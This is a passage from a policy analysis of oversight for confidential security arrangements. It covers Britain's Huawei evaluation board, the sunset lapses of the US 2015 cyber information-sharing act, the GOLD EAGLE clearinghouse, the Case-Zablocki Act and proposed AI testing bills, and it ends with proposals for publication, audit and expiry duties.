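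In 2019 the board said that, when deciding what to publish, it would consider any claim by Huawei that a matter was commercially sensitive, provided that it could still report properly on the risks to Britain. Huawei therefore had no veto over what the board published.

### What the board could not do

Huawei's representatives sat on the board, which unanimously agreed the 2018 and 2019 reports. The company kept supplying code and paying for the centre after both reports. This is good evidence against the claim that a company will cooperate only if the findings stay secret.

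The board had difficulty getting Huawei to change. In September 2018 it asked for a plan to repair the base station software. The security agency and the operators found Huawei's plan unacceptable, gave the company four more weeks and saw no substantive progress. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the board regarded this as a budget without a plan. The board could lower its level of assurance and publish the reasons, but it could not fine Huawei or stop a sale.

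Operators had more power because they could refuse to buy, but they did not always wait for a satisfactory evaluation. The board reported in 2018 that one operator had installed a text-messaging system despite known problems and had not made the expected upgrade to a version that the centre could test.

The reports gave ministers and operators a detailed account of Huawei's faults, but they did not lead to a ban. In January 2020, after two reports had offered only limited assurance, the government still allowed the company a restricted role in 5G networks. It reversed that decision in July because new American sanctions had raised doubts about whether the centre could properly assess Huawei's future products, and it told operators to remove the company's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021, and ministers used it the following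 year to make the removal legally binding.

### Who paid, who chaired and why Huawei cooperated

Huawei's funding of the centre seems to have done less harm than the committee feared, probably because GCHQ controlled the security clearances and led the senior appointments. Critics can reasonably doubt the centre because Huawei, the company it examined, paid every salary and agreed the annual budget. However, the centre's findings became more critical while Huawei was still paying, and its budget for 2018, which included the cost of moving to a new building, was 60 per cent larger than the year before.

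GCHQ's position is a more serious problem. The agency had advised BT on managing the risk from Huawei, helped create the centre, reviewed its technical work and chaired the board that reported on it. When the board published the defects in 2019, the National Cyber Security Centre said finding them was a sign that the model was working properly. This is partly true, but officials could have claimed success after almost any result. If the centre had found few faults, they could have called the equipment safe. An outside body needed to judge whether the whole approach was sound, but the board had excluded that question from the audit.

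Huawei also had unusual reasons to cooperate. The United States and Australia had grown suspicious of the company, and it wanted to show them that a Western government could inspect its products and still allow their use. The committee thought the government had used Huawei's concern for its reputation to persuade it to pay for the centre. Huawei found some publicity value even in the 2019 report, announcing that it confirmed there were no "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in its technology (Huawei, 2019). That overstated the finding, because the centre could not yet establish that the code it had read was the code in use.

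Cooperation became less certain as Huawei's prospects in Britain declined. In a 2021 report, the board disclosed that an unspecified contractual matter, linked to uncertainty about the new telecommunications law, had limited the security agency's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board did not say who was responsible. Huawei promised to keep the centre running on the existing model for 2021, but the report recorded no commitment beyond that year.

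### What could carry over to AI developers

The most useful feature of the arrangement was that the board published a judgement each year and could downgrade it. Journalists and members of Parliament could compare a short phrase like "limited assurance" with the previous year's conclusion, and the board had to explain the change. A similar report on a testing agreement could state whether a developer had supplied its models on time and whether officials had enough access to test them, without describing any attacks.

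Governments could also copy the arrangement's use of security-cleared staff inside the company. These staff could see an AI developer's training records and internal test results, which outside testers may not receive. They would need protection from the developer over pay and promotion, and it should have no say in choosing the auditor. Britain's published memorandums with AI developers create no comparable board or audit.

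AI testing has a problem similar to the one with Huawei's source code. A developer can change a model after officials have tested it, and it often gives them a version without the usual safeguards. An auditor could check whether the company released the same model that officials tested, and what changed in between.

However, the British timetable would be far too slow for AI. The authorities aimed to have the centre examine each relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, and the board reported on each year's work several months after the year ended. AI developers may replace a model within months, so a report would have to appear soon after each major release to affect anyone's decision to use the model.

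Governments may also have less influence over AI developers than Britain had over Huawei. Huawei wanted British approval to help it win customers elsewhere, whereas the leading American developers already have such customers, and both governments want to use their models. A developer that disliked a critical report might lose little by withdrawing from a voluntary agreement, unless its customers or the government insisted on an audit before buying.

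## An information-sharing law that expires

The 2015 US information-sharing act lets companies tell the government about cyber threats in confidence. Like the agreement under which Britain scrutinised Huawei, it depends on companies volunteering. The British agreement had no statutory basis, but Congress wrote the US government's reporting duties into law and gave the act an expiry date. The act has lapsed twice since September 2025, and Congress has extended it three times. Its history is therefore good evidence on whether sunset provisions, clauses that end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, lead anyone to examine a confidential arrangement more closely.

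### The bargain

A bank that finds malicious software on its network may want to warn others, but its lawyers may worry that customers will sue, that a regulator will punish the bank, or that journalists will obtain the warning under FOIA. The act removes most of these risks if what the bank shares counts as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.

The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, bars lawsuits against companies for sharing such information in the prescribed way. Companies can also exchange it with each other without breaking antitrust law, and they keep trade-secret protection and legal privilege. Regulators may not use the information to penalise a company's lawful activities, but they can use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. Officials must apply the act's FOIA exemption "without discretion", so they cannot choose to release a record anyway, as they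 can under some other exemptions.

In return, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to a threat. Sharing is voluntary, and the act does not let agencies make a contract conditional on what a company shares. A similar limit would be useful to AI developers, which sell models to the same government that wants to test them.

### What the government must do

The act protects the shared data but makes the rules for handling it public. The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security had to publish their procedures for receiving information, including penalties for officials who knowingly break the rules. They also had to publish privacy guidelines and review them at least every two years.

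Congress also required several reports. Within a year, agencies had to report how many indicators they had received and which agencies had obtained them. The Government Accountability Office had three years to report on the removal of personal information. Every two years, the inspectors general of six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must jointly review the programme. They examine whether the procedures are adequate, whether officials used the information properly, how often prosecutors relied on it and how it affected privacy. Under the oversight provisions of the U.S. Code, these reports may have a classified annex, but the government must publish the unclassified parts.

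Congress also limited who could collect the data. Companies normally send it through the Department of Homeland Security. The president can open a channel at another agency, except the Pentagon or the NSA, but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and an explanation. The testing center and the White House framework have no comparable statutory duties or limits.

### What the inspectors found

The inspectors' joint reviews have been reassuring. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), compiled by the Intelligence Community's Office of Inspector General, covers 2023 and 2024. The inspectors found that the agencies had sufficient procedures, that sharing had improved and that there were no known harms to privacy, and they made no recommendations. The published report still carries a notice forbidding recipients to pass it on without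 permission.

The Homeland Security inspector general examined more closely whether the programme worked. The department's cyber agency, CISA, runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets members' computers exchange cyber threat indicators in real time. It costs about $1 million a month to run. The figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

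| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 per cent between 2020 and 2024, while the act was continuously in force. The volume of shared indicators collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million, stopped sharing. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns about transferring its data, and that the inspector general did not name the agency.

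The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile. It came mainly from one cybersecurity company that joined in March and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators available to all participants. A legislator who saw only the annual totals would have thought the programme had recovered, even though the programme had about a third as many participants as in 2020. The totals also do not show whether the indicators were useful. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress improving their quality.

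The inspectors asked 135 participants for their views and heard from only ten, all private organisations. Those ten found the service useful, but they may not have been typical.

The inspectors' recommendations also took effect slowly. DHS OIG (2020) recommended hiring staff to improve training and outreach. Four years later the inspector general found that CISA still had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supply data. CISA then began writing one, but had not finished by September 2025. Publishing the reports did not bring a quick remedy, but it let the public follow the failure from one report to the next, which is not possible for any of the AI testing agreements.

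The Treasury's record matters because the department now helps run GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (2026) found the department's sharing in 2023 and 2024 adequate. The auditors checked 122 documents the department had shared and found no personal information. They also noted that the act required several departments to write joint procedures but did not require agencies to follow them. The Treasury wrote its own procedures, which the auditors considered consistent with the joint ones.

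### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress gave the act a ten-year term, ending on 30 September 2025. Since then it has extended the act only for months at a time. Lawyers and journalists often call the act "CISA 2015", although the abbreviation is unrelated to the agency's name.

| Expiry date | What Congress did | Time out of force |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Extended the act on 12 November, in the bill that ended a government shutdown | Six weeks |
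| 30 January 2026 | Extended it on 3 February, in a spending law | A few days |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended it beforehand, in a stopgap spending bill | None |
| 11 December 2026 | Had passed no further extension by late November | Not yet known |

The November extension changed only the expiry date, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* described the February extension the same way. But the February law also applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that had kept sharing information during the lapses therefore regained their protection.

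Congress could still pass a longer renewal before the end of the year. Section 1706 of the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the act to 2035 and define artificial intelligence in it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill, because a vote to proceed failed in July over unrelated disputes about Iran and military spending. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, has also blocked a long renewal while he seeks changes concerning free speech. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that the act was still due to expire on 11 December.

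### What the lapses did to sharing

There is little evidence that the first lapse did much damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that its effect on sharing "appears to have been limited", but gave no figures. Expiry removed the special legal protections for sharing, and companies had to decide whether they could manage without them. Sharing itself remained legal, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Cybersecurity sunset* had explained beforehand. CISA had told its inspector general that it had no immediate plans to close the sharing service if the act expired.

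No one can yet answer the question from the government's own reports, because the latest joint review stops at the end of 2024, nine months before the first lapse, and the next is not due until December 2027. CISA could resolve much of the uncertainty sooner by publishing monthly totals for autumn 2025, though these could mislead if one large contributor had joined or left at the same time.

A six-week lapse is also too short to show what a permanent expiry would do. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the act, which it did. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warned that companies without the protections might become less willing to share, and that the market for outside security services could suffer. It also noted that the Department of Homeland Security had begun building its sharing system under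 other powers, so the technology could survive without the act.

### Did the deadlines lead to scrutiny?

The first deadline did encourage some useful work. Four days before it, the Homeland Security inspector general reported that CISA had no approved plan for what to do after the act expired. Legislators also drafted updates to the act, and the Congressional Research Service set out options, including requiring some companies to share information.

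But Congress did not have the most important review when the act first expired. The inspectors general issued their joint report eleven weeks later, on 18 December 2025, according to Commerce OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). They met their statutory deadline, but Congress had set that deadline and the expiry date in the same law without making sure that the review came first.

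All three extensions were part of spending bills, which legislators had other urgent reasons to pass. Public debate about the act was mainly about how long to extend it and Paul's demands, and the fall in participation seems to have played little part. Bureaucracy Times noted that a recent Government Accountability Office report on AI and cybersecurity relayed experts' calls for long-term renewal but did not mention that the law had lapsed twice.

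Surveillance laws show that expiry dates can achieve more. Under section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA secretly collected Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, before the public and many legislators knew about this use. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. When the section expired in 2015, Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. Congress had to vote because of the expiry date, but legislators needed the leak to know what to change.

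Section 702 of FISA is a more recent and less encouraging example. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also picks up some Americans' messages. Critics have used its renewals to demand that agencies get a warrant before reading the Americans' messages. In April 2026, an 18-month renewal and a revised five-year version both failed, and Congress extended the section for less than two weeks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30* (2026).

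The section lapsed in June, but the surveillance continued under yearly court approvals, according to an article from a site that campaigns against surveillance (Macon, 2026, *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*). If that is right, the deadline put little pressure on the agencies. The critics could still cite specific facts, including a court's finding that the FBI had searched the data for Americans' messages more than 278,000 times in one year, but Congress has no comparable information about GOLD EAGLE.

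### GOLD EAGLE's unpublished terms

The White House launched GOLD EAGLE on 14 July 2026 under section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. It is meant to collect and check reports of software flaws, including those that AI models find, and to help organisations repair the most serious ones first. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with companies that volunteer, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

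At the launch, officials did not name the participating software organisations and infrastructure operators. They also did not say which agency would run the programme from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA gave some details in August, when it and the Treasury introduced software that screens incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then go into the system it already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

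The public can therefore know roughly what happens to a report, but not which companies have joined or what they and the government have promised each other. The list of records the government withheld from Protect Democracy includes no such terms.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to repair first. As Protect Democracy told the court, Geller also raised questions about the Treasury's oversight of the clearinghouse and the funding of its main technology.

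A senior official said at the launch that without the 2015 act "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to The Record, as quoted by Protect Democracy. Industry associations wrote to House leaders in July that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" if the act expired, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

However, the act may not protect every company that takes part. It shields a company that shares information with the government from lawsuits only if the company uses the Homeland Security channel or an exception applies, such as a bank contacting its own regulator about a threat. CISA belongs to that department, so a report sent through its system probably qualifies, but a report sent directly to the Treasury or the Pentagon might not. In Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a cybersecurity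 lawyer warned that giving GOLD EAGLE information about vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Publishing the terms would let companies check whether they would be protected before joining, without revealing any software flaws.

### How Congress could use the renewal

Officials have said that GOLD EAGLE depends on the act, which gives Congress leverage over the administration. It could renew the act on condition that officials publish the terms for joining and give the relevant committees a list of participants. It could also tell the inspectors general to include the clearinghouse in their next review. Protect Democracy argued in September that the public needed the records before Congress voted, because a later release could not influence the decision.

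This leverage is unusual among the AI agreements. Like the White House framework, GOLD EAGLE began under an executive order, but its officials relied on a protection that only Congress can provide.

Congress has not yet used the opportunity. It extended the act in September 2026, two months after the launch, without publicly obtaining GOLD EAGLE's terms. The changes in section 1706, as MeriTalk described them, would not require officials to disclose those terms either. If the section becomes law, the administration will not need another renewal until 2035. Congress could still investigate the clearinghouse or amend the act, but it would have lost its easiest way to obtain the terms.

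The timing also affects who can bargain, because a short extension into 2027 would give the decision to the new Democratic majorities. Section 702 raises the same issue. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of that law, wants to renew it in December because he expects the next Congress to pass a very different version, Macon reported.

Threatening to let the act expire is a crude way to obtain documents, because expiry would mostly hurt the banks, hospitals and utilities that share information, not the officials who withheld the terms. The administration may also doubt that Congress would follow through, since legislators of both parties broadly support the act. As Paul has shown, one senator in the right position can also use a deadline to pursue a different issue.

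### The case against recurring deadlines

Business groups argue that the law's repeated expiry deadlines weaken the country's defences. In a letter of 1 November 2026, 35 associations wrote that the speed of information sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides", and that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws at machine speed. Tatyana Bolton, who leads a coalition of companies that protect industrial equipment, said after attacks on water systems in July that "we can no longer keep doing minor extensions".

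Their concern is reasonable. Joining the automated service requires a written agreement and a dedicated server, and a company may not think this worthwhile if its protection could end in ten weeks. Congress restored the lost protection retroactively in February, but companies could not have been sure in October 2025 that it would. A company under attack may also need to share information before legislators agree on a spending bill.

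The participation figures weaken the argument but don't disprove it. Two-thirds of the participants left while the act still had years to run, so legal certainty was not enough to keep them. CISA's poor outreach, the quality of the data and one agency's security worries all seem to have contributed. Uncertainty could still reduce participation further, particularly among companies deciding whether to join.

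The objection is also much stronger against extensions of a few months than against expiry dates in general. The act had a sunset provision for its first ten years and still gave companies plenty of certainty. The Congressional Research Service noted that a short extension gives Congress time to see how the act works alongside newer laws, while a long one lets companies plan. A term of several years, with a review due well before the end, would preserve most of both advantages, though a deadline can't guarantee that Congress will read the review.

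### What a lapse would mean for withheld records

If the act expired on 11 December, the records that agencies already hold would not become public. The act's final section in the U.S. Code keeps its provisions, including the FOIA exemption, in effect for information obtained before the act lapses. A journalist who requested a 2024 threat indicator after the act expired would still be refused.

A lapse in the act would also not help Protect Democracy obtain the White House framework, which the government withheld partly under this exemption. Officials finished the framework while the act was in force, so if the exemption covers any of the text, it would still cover it after a lapse.

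Information that a company shared after the lapse would be less protected from disclosure. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) listed the limits on FOIA disclosure among the protections that companies lost in October 2025. An agency could still withhold a new record as confidential commercial information, but it would have to justify each refusal under the ordinary rules. Congress might later restore the exemption retroactively, as it did in February, but that would not undo the release of documents an agency had already disclosed.

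A lapse would also end the duty to conduct new joint reviews, because the expiry date applies to the oversight provisions as well as the companies' protections. Inspectors general could still conduct reviews under their general powers, but nobody would have to deliver the report due in December 2027, which should be the first to cover the period when GOLD EAGLE began. Congress could have avoided this by letting the reporting duties outlast the rest of the act.

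Companies might also turn to an older law that hides more from the public. It exempts from disclosure information about critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security, if the company asks for protection in writing. The U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* expressly extends this exemption to the company's identity, whereas the 2015 act's exemption refers only to the indicators and defensive measures. If GOLD EAGLE's participants used the older law during a lapse, outsiders could have even more trouble identifying them.

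## Proposals for reporting, audit and expiry in AI security agreements

In *All the President's Spies* (2008), Jon Michaels argued that intelligence partnerships between government and business needed notification and outside review. The 2015 information-sharing act required reports and inspections for one voluntary programme and set an expiry date for it. Current proposals for AI include similar measures, but some would also legally require developers to participate.

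Soon after the disclosures about the NSA and the telephone companies, Michaels described how officials obtained information from businesses through informal understandings. A subpoena or warrant is a document that the company can contest and that a judge or committee can later examine. An informal request may leave no such document, in which case the safeguards that Congress built around formal orders are not triggered.

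With notification, somebody outside the agency would know that a partnership exists. Review would also reveal later changes to it, such as the NSA starting to search the SHAMROCK tapes for Americans' telegrams.

Any such scheme must specify who notifies Congress. Officials know the terms but may prefer not to disclose them. Requiring companies to report would give Congress a second source, and executives could no longer rely on an official's assurance that everything was in order. But a company would then risk a penalty by joining a partnership it was free to refuse.

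### The precedent in foreign affairs

The Case-Zablocki Act is the closest US precedent for reporting non-binding texts. Congress passed it in 1972, after a subcommittee discovered military base and assistance agreements that legislators had not known about. It originally covered only binding agreements with foreign governments.

To examine how well the act worked, three law professors, Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, sued the State Department under FOIA and obtained its reporting records for thousands of agreements made between 1989 and early 2017. According to *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (Hollis, 2026), they found reports still arrived late and often came with perfunctory or ambiguous legal justifications. In a separate article, they found that officials were making more non-binding agreements, which the act did not cover. The best-known example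 was the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

Congress closed much of that gap in December 2022 through a provision in the annual defence bill. Every month, the State Department must now send Congress the text and legal basis of important non-binding instruments. It must also publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect.

Congress also ordered the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to audit the department every three years for nine years. The first audit, GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), covered 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Hollis counted 88 of these as non-binding. The department reported 90 of the 311 late, by an average of more than two monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials concluded it.

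The department reported and published non-binding texts more reliably than binding agreements. It reported 25 per cent of non-binding texts late, compared with 30 per cent of binding agreements. GAO estimated from a sample that the department had published all the non-binding texts it was required to publish, 78 per cent of them on time. For binding agreements, the figures were 77 per cent and 38 per cent. Officials can therefore run a publication system for informal documents, although the department published some of them late.

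But these figures cover only the instruments the department reported. GAO found that the department never asked other agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything, so nobody knows how many instruments are missing. The department rejected GAO's recommendation to start asking. It also gave Congress the same paragraph about the president's constitutional powers as the legal basis for every non-binding instrument. An agency reporting an AI agreement could likewise use a stock paragraph as its legal basis.

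Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, thinks compliance has got worse since March 2025. He cites, among other evidence, a lawsuit in which the publisher of Lawfare alleges that the department published some texts late and others not at all.

### What the act offers AI oversight

The power the act gives to individual legislators may be its most useful part for AI. A non-binding instrument counts as important if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee writes to the secretary of state about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangement under which El Salvador detained people removed from the United States. The State Department included the diplomatic notes in its report the next month, according to Congressional Research Service's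 *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The senators who asked about the White House framework did not have this power.

A duty to publish can also help outsiders sue. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge let most of the Lawfare publisher's claims proceed, reasoning that people are injured when they are denied information that a statute requires the government to publish. Other courts also require proof that the missing information caused further harm. Even so, a similar duty for AI agreements would partly solve the problem that most outsiders lack standing to sue, and they would not have to request the document under FOIA first.

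Congress should not copy the whole act, which exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The same exemption in an AI law would probably cover the NSA's part in the White House framework, including the agency's choice of models. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the act requires officials to write down oral agreements only if they are binding. If an AI law copied that rule, officials could ask a developer by telephone to delay a release and leave no written record of a non-binding agreement.

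The act already covers a few AI instruments. The State Department has reported a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI. The definition also includes instruments made with foreign "non-state actors", so a memorandum between the testing center and a French developer might qualify, but one with OpenAI, a US company, would not.

### Bills that keep testing voluntary

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would establish the testing center in statute and instruct its director to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, both classified and unclassified. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none in June but put off possible changes to the center's funding, according to Roll Call (2026).

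The draft of 16 June would do little to open the agreements to scrutiny. The commerce secretary would report every year to one committee in each chamber on the center's budget, its goals, its consultations with other agencies and the state of international competition. The report would not have to include the agreements' terms, the number of models tested or the test results. The director "may" publish an evaluation but is not required to.

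The draft would also give developers more control than they are publicly known to have now. The center would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer had supplied, and that material would be exempt from FOIA. No government could use the material to regulate the developer's related activities. On a broad reading, this would bar the Commerce Department from restricting a model over a danger the center found in the developer's own test data. This might encourage developers to be frank, but it would remove one of the few possible consequences of a bad result.

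The whole section would expire five years after enactment. Unlike the 2015 information-sharing act, the draft has no clause preserving the FOIA exemption for material that companies supplied before the expiry date. Developers that had relied on the exemption might therefore lose it when the section expires, and would then have to rely on the ordinary protection for confidential commercial information.

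A bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would also establish the center by law. The center would assess AI systems using information that is already public or that companies volunteer, so testing would remain voluntary under this bill too. It would meet with agencies and businesses twice a year to exchange methods. The bill also includes a section on a progress report.

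Congress could use the defence and intelligence authorisation bills to impose stronger duties. These bills pass almost every year, and Congress has already used a defence bill to extend the Case-Zablocki Act to non-binding texts. A clause requiring the NSA to report on the framework would have a better chance in one of them than as a separate bill. The best-known AI-related provision in this year's House defence bill, section 1706, concerns the 2015 act and would not open any testing agreement to scrutiny.

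### Bills that would replace voluntary participation

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of nearly 270 pages that would require the largest developers to report serious incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They then split it into 11 bills so that a single text would not have to go to as many as eight committees. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most ambitious of the 11, contains the safety rules and is now before the U.S. House of Representatives.

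That bill would put duties directly on companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duties would grow with a company's revenue and spending on AI. All of these developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. "Large" developers would also have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed them.

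"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would judge at least every six months whether the plans were good enough. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for a softer version first. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and justify each redaction.

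The bill sets expiry dates for emergency orders. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it based on new findings. Congress would receive a copy of either order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary.

Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A similar order could therefore begin and end without any ruling on whether it was justified, though the company could demand a hearing inside the department and Congress would see the reasons for the order.

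The same section would make informal pressure riskier for officials. It would be the only lawful way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt, which might include a private request to hold back a model. But a developer that preferred to comply would not sue, and officials could give a different reason for the restriction, such as foreign policy.

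The FRONTIER Act would not require anyone to publish the White House framework or the testing agreements. It would also let a developer postpone the public report on a new model released only in confidence for security reasons, as long as the Commerce Department received a copy of the report. A model shared only with trusted partners would probably qualify. The bill therefore requires much more disclosure from companies about themselves than from the government about its dealings with them.

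Nolan reported that Trahan argued AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom, 2026).

Another bill, by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test AI models. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

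The table compares the Case-Zablocki Act with the two House bills.

| | Case-Zablocki Act | AI Security and Innovation Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports to whom | The State Department to Congress and the public | The commerce secretary to two committees | Developers to the Commerce Department and the public; the department to Congress |
| What they report | Texts and their legal basis | Budget, goals and competition | Risk plans, incidents, audits and emergency orders |
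| Who audits | GAO | No outside auditor specified | Independent auditors and licensed verifiers |
| What expires | No expiry date for the reporting duties | The whole section, after five years | Emergency orders |
| New duties for developers | None | None unless they sign an agreement | Many, with fines |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. At that time, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

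### An illustrative package for the White House framework

Congress could also regulate the officials who run the framework while leaving developers free to stay out. It could do this by adding four requirements to the defence bill it will probably pass in December 2027: publication, a classified annex, an audit by inspectors general and an expiry date two years later.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA would have 30 days to publish the seven-page framework and a list of the developers that had joined. The 120 days allowed by the Case-Zablocki Act would be too long, because a developer might replace its model in that time. Officials could redact details of how they store models. A named official at each agency would also have to confirm in writing that no other document governed the reviews, a step the State Department refused to take for foreign agreements.

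The law would have to state expressly that it overrides section 6 of the National Security Agency Act, the provision that defeated EPIC.

Congress might extend the duty beyond the framework, because agreements made under a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 could otherwise remain unpublished. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, possibly including joint testing.

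In a classified annex, the NSA would give the intelligence committees the threshold for a covered frontier model and the benchmark behind it. The annex would also list each model the NSA had designated, how long each review took and what officials had asked the developer to change. The committees that oversee the Treasury and CISA would need access too, because their members would otherwise be questioning officials about a process hidden from the members. The committees should keep the annex on file for later members.

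In the audit, inspectors general would examine how officials chose the trusted partners. For every approval letter, they could check whether officials had written criteria, applied them consistently and recorded why they rejected other candidates. They could also compare the approvals with the lists developers proposed, and look for signs of favouritism towards donors or insiders. The public version of the audit would give the criteria, the number of partners in each industry and the auditors' conclusion, without naming the partners.

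The Office of the National Cyber Director, which answered the FOIA requests about the framework, would be hard to audit because it is part of the White House and has no inspector general. Congress could assign that part of the audit to GAO, but GAO has struggled to obtain White House records. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its lawsuit for documents about Vice President Cheney's energy task force. Inspectors general can also be removed, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025. A joint audit by several offices would be harder to stop by removing one person.

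**Expiry.** The agencies' authority to run the reviews would end in December 2029 unless Congress renewed it. The auditors would report by March 2029, avoiding the mistake in the 2015 act, whose joint review arrived after the law had first lapsed. A new president would have taken office that January, with little reason to defend a predecessor's choices. The duty to report on past reviews and the protection for companies' secrets should continue after the agencies' authority expires.

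### Where duties would reach the companies

Most of the package would bind only officials, but each part could be extended to companies.

| Part | What agencies must do | When a company would acquire a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Release the text and the list of members | If developers that stayed out had to explain why |
| Classified annex | Report on models they have reviewed | If developers had to report powerful models they had not submitted |
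| Audit | Open their files on trusted partners | If an inspector general subpoenaed the company's own records |
| Expiry | Stop the reviews unless Congress renews them | If the renewal made reviews compulsory |

The audit could reach companies without any new law, because inspectors general can already subpoena documents from private businesses. A developer that joined the framework might have to hand over emails about which customers it had recommended. Congress could limit this by telling auditors to rely on government files unless they found evidence of wrongdoing.

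Only companies have the information needed to answer some questions, such as whether a developer released the same version that officials tested. If Congress wanted an answer for every model, it would have to require developers to certify the answer. A developer could still avoid this duty by leaving the framework, unless the law also applied to developers outside it.

### Would developers withdraw?

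The main objection to oversight of a voluntary programme is that it gives companies a reason to leave. A developer already has to spend time on a review and accept the risk that its model will leak. If committees and auditors may later examine the file, it also has to consider embarrassing findings, legal costs and interest from rivals. The Congressional Research Service warned that the framework would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. With oversight, reviews might be better supervised but cover fewer models.

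The strength of this objection depends on what Congress asks for. Publishing the procedure would place little burden on a developer and would give it a written copy of terms that it now has to remember. An audit of officials could also help a company that suspected them of favouring a rival. A subpoena for a developer's internal emails would give it a much stronger reason to leave the agreement.

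Experience elsewhere gives the objection limited support. Huawei kept paying for its British centre after the oversight board published severe criticism. Foreign governments have continued to sign non-binding documents with the United States since the State Department had to start publishing them, including some on sensitive subjects such as the transfer of detainees. However, nobody can count the agreements that governments decided against, or made orally to avoid the law.

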